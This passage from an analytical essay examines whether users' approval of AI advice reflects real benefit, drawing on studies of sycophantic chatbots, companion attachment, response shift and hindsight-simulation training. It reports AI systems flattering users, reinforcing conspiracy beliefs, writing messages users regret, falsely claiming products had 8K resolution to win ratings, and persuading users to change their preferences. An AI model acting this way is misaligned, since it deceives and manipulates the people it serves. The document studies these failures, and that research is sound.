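So people can rate an answer highly just after it has made them worse judges of the matter. This differs from choice blindness, in which raters defend an answer they never chose, because these people did prefer the flattering answers. Cheng and colleagues measured everything in one session, so we can't tell whether the people who felt no need to apologise later regretted not apologising.

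### Regret among Claude users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect people's privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. They also looked for signs of what people thought after acting on Claude's answers.

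Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, illustrates the study's three categories with someone deciding whether to quit a job. They fit Ana's decision just as well:

- Reality distortion: the adviser convinces Ana, wrongly, that she isn't qualified for the new job.
- Value judgment distortion: the adviser gets her to put her job title ahead of the creative work she really cares about.
- Action distortion: the adviser writes her letter to the employer, and she sends it although it doesn't express what she thinks.

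Researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations that could have such effects. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, and severe potential in the other two categories was rarer still.

They then looked for signs that the harm had occurred. For actions and value judgments, the main sign was regret or resentment, such as a person writing that they should have trusted their own intuition. For beliefs, the sign was evidence that the person had adopted a false belief, often that they had acted on it. By these signs, reality distortion had occurred in 0.048 per cent of the conversations (about 720) and action distortion in 0.018 per cent (about 270). The researchers found no such case of value judgment distortion in the December sample.

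Two summaries, each covering about 50 conversations, describe what happened to these people. In the first, people had sent messages written or coached by the AI to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the words weren't theirs. In the second, people had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs, but most still held them and expressed no regret.

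Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. The share was well below average when there were signs that someone had acted or judged against their own values, but still above average when someone had adopted a false belief.

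People regret an outcome only if they have a standard by which it looks bad. A woman who has sent her sister an AI-written message still knows how she talks to her sister, so she can tell that the message was wrong. A man who now believes that the police are following him will judge the chatbot by that belief, and may conclude that it was the only one to tell him the truth. He is much like Bob, the hypothetical man whom an AI system converts to conspiracy theories. Using regret as the only sign of harm would have missed most people like him, although false beliefs were the more common harm in the December sample.

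The difference in ratings comes partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised many distorted actions by the person's regret, and people who regret taking advice rarely give it a thumbs up. They recognised false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make. If someone sent a message that betrayed their values and never realised it, the study would probably not have counted it as a harm. We therefore can't use these ratings to work out how often each kind of harm leads to regret, but they show that people can be very pleased with a conversation that has misled them.

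Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation on its own, so they could not know if a user regretted a message a week later and never went back to tell Claude. They interviewed no users afterwards and had no comparison group. The people who rate conversations may be unusual, since they tend to react to answers that stand out as very good or very bad.

The researchers tested whether training already discourages such answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each and picked the best with a reward model of the kind used to train chatbots. The answers it picked were harmful about as often as the rest.

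### Asking again after two or three weeks

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

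By then, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those who had discussed their careers, 65 per cent said so. People who had followed the advice scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not when asked whether it had made them feel better. Their well-being had also improved more.

The control group gave much the same answers, so these figures alone do not show that the advice worked. About 60 per cent of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, and they also rated the suggestions about one point higher than those who had not. Overall, people who had discussed a serious problem were no more likely than people who had talked about their hobbies to say that the advice had made them feel better, and the two groups' well-being was about the same.

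So if Ana said that her adviser made her feel better, this would be very weak evidence that discussing her career had helped. People who act on suggestions may already have been ready to change something, or may have wanted to please the researchers. The trial doesn't show that the personal advice was useless, because suggestions about hobbies may also help people, and every participant talked to a chatbot. Three weeks is also too short to find out how most career decisions turn out.

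The results depended on when people were asked. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier just after a brief chat with an AI about emotional topics than after writing about the same topics in a journal. Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of boost may not last.

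### Getting used to an AI companion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with the same AI every weekday for four weeks and answered questions about it many times. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions act warm and eager for friendship and others formal and distant.

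After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per conversation, and ratings of the distant ones had risen by about 0.19. People never found either kind clearly more helpful, so usefulness doesn't seem to explain why the distant versions' ratings rose. More likely, both groups were getting used to the AI they had.

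Waiting probably made these ratings more informative. Part of the warm versions' early advantage was novelty, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate long-run approval of such behaviour. If Ana had found her adviser delightful in the first week, hedonic adaptation would make her later opinion more measured.

But people's desire for companionship did not fade as their enjoyment did. Over the month, they reported growing sadness when conversations ended, and it grew faster with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. About 23 per cent of participants grew more attached to the AI but came to like it less. A developer who measured approval by whether people came back could easily mistake this for growing satisfaction.

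After a month, users of the warm version did not differ detectably from users of the distant version in depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties or general well-being. People who had discussed personal and emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, although they had found their conversations more engaging at the start.

### When the standard rises

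An AI system can also change the standards people use to judge the rest of their lives. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. People with the flattering version consistently found it more helpful and felt better after using it.

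However, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. They spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did, and there was no clear sign that they felt less understood by those people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot had raised their expectations of friends and relatives by offering understanding without any effort.

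If so, this is an example of response shift, a change in the standards or meanings a person uses when answering the same question at two times. These people seem to have raised their standard for a satisfactory conversation, whereas the tenant who gave up on her heating lowered her standard for a satisfactory flat. They became harder for their friends to please but remained happy with the chatbot, so asking them only about the chatbot would not have revealed the change.

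The difference was small, and the explanation is less certain than the result. Ibrahim and colleagues support it by showing that people were less satisfied if they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. But the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, and nobody asked the participants' friends for their view. Perhaps three weeks of flattery made some participants less pleasant to be around, and their friends responded to that.

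Letting people choose a chatbot may not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds without being told which was which, and 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

Even a few days of use can affect people's opinions of an AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Some versions had information about the user from a survey or earlier conversations, and another had none. Changes in how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. As with the listeners who came to enjoy Pakistani folk music, familiarity may explain part of a later rating.

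Non-randomised evidence is harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being later, through less contact with other people. But people whose friendships were already fading may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Among the 331 participants still using chatbots at the follow-up, intensity of use at the start did not predict later well-being.

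The longest of the randomised trials lasted about a month, but Ana has had a year to adapt. We can't tell from the trials whether effects like these would grow, level off or disappear over a year.

### Showing the judge the consequences

Developers can't wait a year for every rating, and it would be wrong to give people bad advice just to see what happens. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, a chatbot helps customers shop:

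1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks about three products. Only the chatbot can see their full details.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer may discover that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. A simulated evaluator compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and chooses the one with the better service.
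5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the chosen episode.

In the usual method, the evaluator judges without the third step. When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot this way, its ratings rose while its real value to customers fell. In one case, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

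An evaluator who doesn't know the outcome has to predict it, and a chatbot can make that prediction more favorable by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't improve a simulated outcome, because the simulation doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the product.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. After choosing, each person rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and this choice was used to measure regret.

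| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing has a value of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a value of −1. The value of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when a suitable product was available for £400 has a value of 0.8.

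People first rated the two chatbots about the same, though one was much worse for its customers. Once they knew the outcome, they rated that one clearly lower. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the model trained this way averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on immediate judgments and 0.44 for the original model.

Developers hoped to gain this advantage by asking Ana a year later. If the adviser told her that her old job was secure and the firm then laid her off, she would rate the advice very differently after the layoff than before it.

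### A judge whom the advice has changed

Hindsight simulation corrects for ignorance of the consequences, but it assumes that the judge's preferences stay the same. Liang and colleagues define the value of advice to a person as

utility = Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, *a*ₜ is what the person does, *r* is the resulting reward, and γ determines how much later steps count. The person's preferences, θ, are the same at every step, whereas in Carroll and colleagues' model they can change between steps. The argument that hindsight improves training therefore doesn't apply to a system that changes what people want.

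The experiment didn't test this either. Liang and colleagues gave each participant a requirement and revealed the outcome soon after the purchase, so nobody had enough time to get used to a disappointing television.

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. The shop's chatbot can tell her so, lie, or persuade her that she doesn't need 8K. The invented ratings below show how hindsight would affect training.

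| What the chatbot does | Rating at once | Rating after she learns the outcome | Value by her original requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that no television has 8K, so she buys nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claims falsely that one has 8K, and she buys it | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Persuades her that she doesn't need 8K, and she buys an ordinary television | 5 | 5 | −1 |

Collecting ratings in hindsight removes the reward for lying, but persuasion now gets the highest ratings. That may be the right result. If she could not have seen the difference from her sofa, the chatbot taught her something useful, and her original requirement was a poor standard. But she would give the same ratings if it had talked her out of something she would have enjoyed.

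A simulation would let Ana judge the consequences of each choice before she got used to them, which she couldn't do if she waited a year. An adviser could describe a likely year in each city and ask which she preferred. She might still misjudge what only experience could teach her, and the adviser might already have influenced her while they talked. If the adviser also told her that she would be glad she stayed, her later adaptation would count in favour of staying. It would also count if developers replaced the simulation with her real opinion a year later, which is close to a final-reward objective.

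Hindsight may help little once the person judging an outcome has changed, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs. Some had already lost money or damaged their relationships by acting on those beliefs, so they did not need a simulation to see the consequences. Most still thought the beliefs were true.

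## Ways to separate adaptation from benefit in collected judgments

Like AI developers, governments and employers steer people and then ask whether they are pleased. They had trouble earlier than AI developers did with steering that changes how people judge the outcome. They often use nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out, which steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

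The standard is easy to apply when people already wanted what the nudge brought about, because their later approval agrees with their earlier preference. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Edna, a professor who had long meant to join her university's pension scheme and is glad when the university enrols her. It also describes Ted, who wants to stop smoking but can't until the government puts pictures of lung cancer on cigarette packets.

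Mary is a harder case. She prefers whichever health plan she starts with by default, whether it is the cheap Bronze plan or the more expensive Gold one. Thomas, who is seriously ill, has an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it. He would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that both would be content either way.

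Sunstein accepts that when people's judgments depend on which nudge they received, those judgments can't tell us which nudge to use. His standard, that people be better off as judged by themselves, still excludes nudges that they dislike afterwards. To choose among the rest, he would inquire directly into people's welfare or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. The economist Robert Sugden had questioned the standard. In his reply to Sunstein, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), he objects that if the judgment of Thomas, a patient, depends on how his doctor frames the choice, it can't determine which frame the doctor should use. He also doubts that Thomas has a stable underlying preference to uncover.

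Ana's adviser is in the same position as the doctor. To learn whether its advice served her, we need to compare her gladness with something the advice did not shape.

### Writing down the criteria first

One easy precaution is to ask Ana, before the adviser has said anything, what would make her decision a success. She might write that she wants to learn a new skill, see her parents every month and save £3,000. A year later, somebody can compare what happened with her list, which still records her original hopes even if she has since lowered them.

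The timing matters because an adviser that helped her write the list could suggest things that were going to happen anyway. The criteria also have to be specific. If she writes "be happy at work", she will judge a year later whether she is happy by the standards she has then.

Health researchers have a more detailed version. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes a questionnaire on which patients name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points among them by importance. The overall score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its share of the points. Suppose Ana divides her points before the decision and again a year later, when she also rates each area out of 100.

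| Area | Points before | Points a year later | Rating a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Family | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Friends | 15 | 25 | 80 |
| Health | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Money | 5 | 5 | 60 |

Her life scores 61 by her earlier priorities and 78 by her present ones. The 17-point difference comes entirely from her now caring less about work and more about family and friends. The scores don't show whether she has talked herself out of an ambition or discovered that it was never worth much. Comparing them also requires that she mean the same thing by a rating of 30 as she did a year ago, which we can't check with this questionnaire.

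### Asking about the past by today's standards

The term "response shift" comes from an education study that George Howard's group published in 1979. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts that participants in a programme meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that it had helped. Howard's group suspected that the participants' standard for dogmatism had changed. They proposed a "then-test", in which people rate themselves after the programme and then immediately rate how they were before it, so that they use the same standard for both.

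*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rates his pain as 8 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks he should have called the earlier pain a 6.

recorded improvement: 8 − 5 = 3

improvement by his present standard: 6 − 5 = 1

change in his standard: 8 − 6 = 2

If his memory is right, two of the three points of apparent relief came from a change in how he uses the scale. Ana could re-rate her past in the same way. Suppose she rated her job 6 a year ago and rates it 8 now. If she says that by today's standard it was already an 8, her job hasn't improved and she has become easier to please.

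Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies of response shift, most of which detected it. Changes in how people used a scale were typically between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. In the earlier calculation with invented approval rates, Ana's approval was still useful evidence even with a larger shift.

But the then-test assumes people remember how they were. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions. The patients answered them before radiotherapy and again on the last day of treatment, then once more about the week before the first interview. Only 60 of 162 answers about the past referred to the same period as the original answer and described the patient's condition in a similar way. One man said his health had not interfered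 with his social life in the week before treatment, but he was thinking of the time before his diagnosis.

Patients didn't reliably keep to one standard within a single sitting. They changed what they were comparing themselves with more often between the two sets of answers they gave on the last day (83 times) than between the two ordinary ratings, about six weeks apart (70 times). Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues conclude that the then-test may only replace one set of biases with another.

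The then-test also can't distinguish a changed standard from a faulty memory. The patients with new colostomies seem to have misremembered how much their well-being had improved, but their error would count as response shift on a then-test. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* reports an attempt to adjust older hospital patients' then-test answers for errors of recall. Ana would have to think back a year, so before she rates her working week again, it might help her to read a description of it that she wrote at the time.

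### Rating other people on the same scale

Anchoring vignettes avoid the problem of memory by having people rate fictional characters as well as themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, tried them on the question of how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". People answered for themselves and then for five characters, none of whom had clean drinking water:

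- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could help, but have said that industrial development comes first.
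- Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

Moses has the same amount of say whoever reads about him. If one reader gives him "no say" and another gives him "some say", they must be using the words differently. King and colleagues therefore replace each person's answer with its position among that person's own ratings of the characters. Write *y* for the person's self-rating and *z*₁ to *z*ⱼ for their ratings of *J* characters, from the one with the least say to the one with the most. The corrected score *C* is

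1 if *y* < *z*₁

2 if *y* = *z*₁

3 if *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂

and so on, up to 2*J* + 1 if the person rates themselves above every character. Suppose Jane is the only character. A woman who claims "some say" but gives Jane "a lot of say" scores 1. A man who claims only "little say" but gives Jane "no say at all" scores 3, so he comes out ahead although his own answer was lower.

King and colleagues put the questions to 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. The Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed the order. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

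This is what we would expect if people with little political influence had come to count very little as "some say", as Sen might predict. The vignettes can't show whether these people lowered their standard or always had it. To detect a change in Ana's standard, we would ask her to rate her own job and the same fictional jobs before her decision and a year later. If her rating of her own job rises from 6 to 8, and her rating of the same dull fictional job rises from 4 to 6, her standard has probably fallen.

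The method assumes that everyone understands the characters' situations in the same way, and that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the characters. The first assumption would fail if some readers thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections. King and colleagues note that the second would fail if people who felt inferior to the characters set a higher threshold for saying that they themselves had "a lot of say".

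That second assumption is doubtful in some of the cases that worry Sen and Nussbaum most. A woman who has given up hope for herself may still be indignant on behalf of a stranger. She would rate her own wages as fair and a fictional woman's identical wages as unfair, and the correction would place her above the fictional woman even though they earn the same. An interviewer who knew her wages could take a large gap of this kind as a warning.

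Vignettes also make surveys longer, since King and colleagues usually use five to seven for each question. Their statistical model lets researchers give the vignettes to only a sample of respondents, but it requires further assumptions about how standards vary.

### Assigning the advice at random

We can't use any of these tools to learn whether Ana would have been just as glad if she had moved. That requires a comparison group, preferably one that researchers assign at random, as Levitt did with his coin tosses.

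The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people discussed either a personal problem or their hobbies with a chatbot, also shows how a comparison group can keep researchers from wrongly concluding that advice did harm. Two to three weeks later, about 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Without the hobbies group, a critic could have blamed the personal advice for the worse symptoms.

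Researchers can make a comparison without withholding advice. Luettgau and colleagues also randomly gave some versions of the chatbot access to personal details. People with those versions followed the advice more often, 78 per cent against 74 per cent, and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. Developers could compare two versions of Ana's adviser this way without knowingly giving anyone bad advice.

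The comparison has to be between the groups the researchers assigned. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

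Random assignment is expensive when the outcome takes a year to appear, and it can't make a question informative if nearly everyone answers it the same way, as the women in the Turnaway Study did.

### Offering the option again

Elster's reversibility test gives people another chance at what they passed up, which can expose sour grapes. But Mary would turn down the exchange in both worlds, so her refusal is no evidence of which health plan is better for her.

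It would help to offer the swap to people in both situations. Suppose an employer with offices in both cities lets everyone swap after a year, at its own expense. If 5 per cent of those who stayed and 5 per cent of those who moved accept, people may just be sticking with what they have. If 30 per cent of those who stayed accept but only 5 per cent of those who moved, that is evidence in favour of moving. Even then, people like Ana may refuse because of someone they have met, so the employer should also make the offer early, before many of them have formed such ties.

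Making people a real offer costs far more than asking them a question, but what they do can differ greatly from what they say. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70 per cent agreed that they did. Sugden points out that the question began by telling them that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people choose to restrain themselves, for example by using a "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one for every 900 users. Neither number measures how many people need help, since some of those who most need the button won't press it.

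When researchers can't repeat the offer, they can ask people who have left the situation. If former employees of Ana's firm think much less of the job than current ones do, the current employees may have adapted to it. But people who disliked the job were more likely to leave, and those who left have since got used to something else. They may also misremember the job, as former colostomy patients perhaps misremembered their experience. Employees who lost their jobs because an office closed would give better evidence than those who resigned, since their departure had little to do with whether they liked the work.

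### Revealing the influence

Sugden doubts that Thomas would stay content with his decision. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. An interviewer could test Ana in the same way, by showing her how the adviser steered her and the best case it could have made for moving. The interviewer would then ask again whether she is glad she stayed.

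If she changes her mind, her approval depended on having heard only one side. But the new material also influences her, and by Sugden's own argument her second judgment has no automatic authority over her first. Researchers can still measure that influence by showing half the participants the case for the option they rejected and the other half a new case for the one they chose. People who still approve after seeing the opposing case have passed a harder test, though they may pass only because a year of habit has made the other option unthinkable.

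The test takes little extra work if researchers already plan to explain the study to participants. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, told everyone at the end which version of the AI they had been talking to and let them withdraw their data. They could have asked people to rate the advice again at that point. If the decision was as serious as having an operation, though, researchers would have to consider whether it is kind to make someone doubt a choice they can't undo.

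### Training on outcomes instead of approval

Some facts about Ana's year don't depend on her attitude to it, such as how much she saved and whether she learned a new skill. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers "optimize for outcomes, not approval". They would judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds and medical advice by the patient's health, using measures fixed before the system answers. They argue that a system can win over a person who rates it through flattery, which doesn't change the outcome.

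Asking for ratings later may not be enough to separate adaptation from benefit. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reports that people often revised their ratings of AI answers after acting on them, and recommends follow-up ratings tied to those actions. Such ratings would catch advice that failed in practice, but the rater may still have adapted to the failure. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting long-term measures, such as signs that users are losing skills, and using them as rewards or constraints in training.

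One objection is that someone has to choose which outcomes count. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that one could score advice about education by the student's later earnings, autonomy or contribution to civic life. They answer that the user's goal determines which measure to use, and that when the goal itself is disputed, people can legitimately make different trade-offs.

That answer works well for someone who already has a clear goal, such as lowering her blood pressure. But people often ask for advice because they don't yet know what they want. If the adviser helps Ana decide that her goal is a quiet life, it can then score well by keeping her where she is. A goal can also be adaptive before any adviser is involved. Jayamma might have asked only to keep her job at the brick kiln, and a system that secured it would have met her goal without raising her wages.

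Choosing a wider set of outcomes brings the trade-offs back. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for training that accounts for long-term well-being, and considers people's thinking abilities, relationships, feelings, and sense of agency and identity. Staying might be better for Ana's relationships and moving better for her abilities, so someone would still have to weigh one against the other. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* argues that no single score can settle every question about a user's interests, and that researchers should state which changes would count as harmful and why.

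Kazeev and Phan also warn that patients who are overconfident about a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, so a system that developers reward only for health could learn to exaggerate. They would therefore require the system to be honest even when dishonesty would produce a better result. Without such a rule, an adviser that developers reward for Ana's savings could lie to her about rents in the other city.

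How well an outcome measure tracks benefit also depends on whether the theory of well-being behind it is right. For a hedonist, the outcome is how Ana feels, and her bank balance is at best evidence of that.

### A trial with two advisers

A hypothetical trial shows how researchers could use approval and earlier criteria together. Four hundred people face a decision like Ana's, and each first writes down what would make it a success. Researchers then randomly assign half to an adviser that asks about their aims and half to one that mainly reassures them. A year later, everyone says whether they approve of the outcome, and an assessor checks whether it met their criteria without knowing which adviser they had.

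| | Questioning adviser | Reassuring adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Approve a year later | 184 (92%) | 180 (90%) |
| Met the criteria they had set | 140 (70%) | 90 (45%) |

The approval rates give us almost no reason to prefer either adviser. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 8 points in favour of the questioning adviser to 4 points in favour of the other. We also cannot conclude that nine in ten people were well served, because they might have approved of the other option too.

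The difference in criteria is much too large to be due to chance, with a plausible range of about 16 to 34 points. Because the researchers assigned the advisers at random, we can conclude that the questioning adviser helped more people get what they had said they wanted.

The two rows together also show how little approval depends on meeting the criteria. Of the 200 people with the reassuring adviser, 110 missed their criteria, but only 20 disapproved. So at least 90 of the 110, or 82 per cent, approved anyway. Even if everyone who met their criteria approved, they would be only 1.2 times (1 ÷ 0.82) as likely to approve as the rest. If meeting the criteria were the same as benefiting, approval would be very weak evidence of benefit.

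But it isn't the same, because people learn. Some of those 90 may have found something better than what they wrote down, as Ana did if she hoped for a promotion and got an excellent teacher instead. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* reports that patients often change their goals during treatment and are surprised by what they come to feel. One said, "I never knew that I could feel like this." She could hardly have listed that feeling as a criterion beforehand. The questioning adviser may even have held people to aims they would have done better to drop.

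The researchers could therefore ask everyone to write a new list after the year and score both groups by both lists. If the questioning adviser did better on both, its advantage would hold whether we trust people's earlier or later standards. This test is similar to unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to meet every standard the person might hold.

If the lists disagreed, the researchers could show both to people who haven't yet made the same decision, and explain why the earlier participants changed their minds. This resembles Sunstein's suggestion to look at what informed people choose. These people haven't had a year to get used to either outcome, so if they adopt the later criteria after hearing the reasons, those reasons probably reflect something the participants learned. If only people who have lived with the outcome find the reasons convincing, they may have adapted,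 or they may know something they can't explain to anyone else, as Paul thinks parents do.
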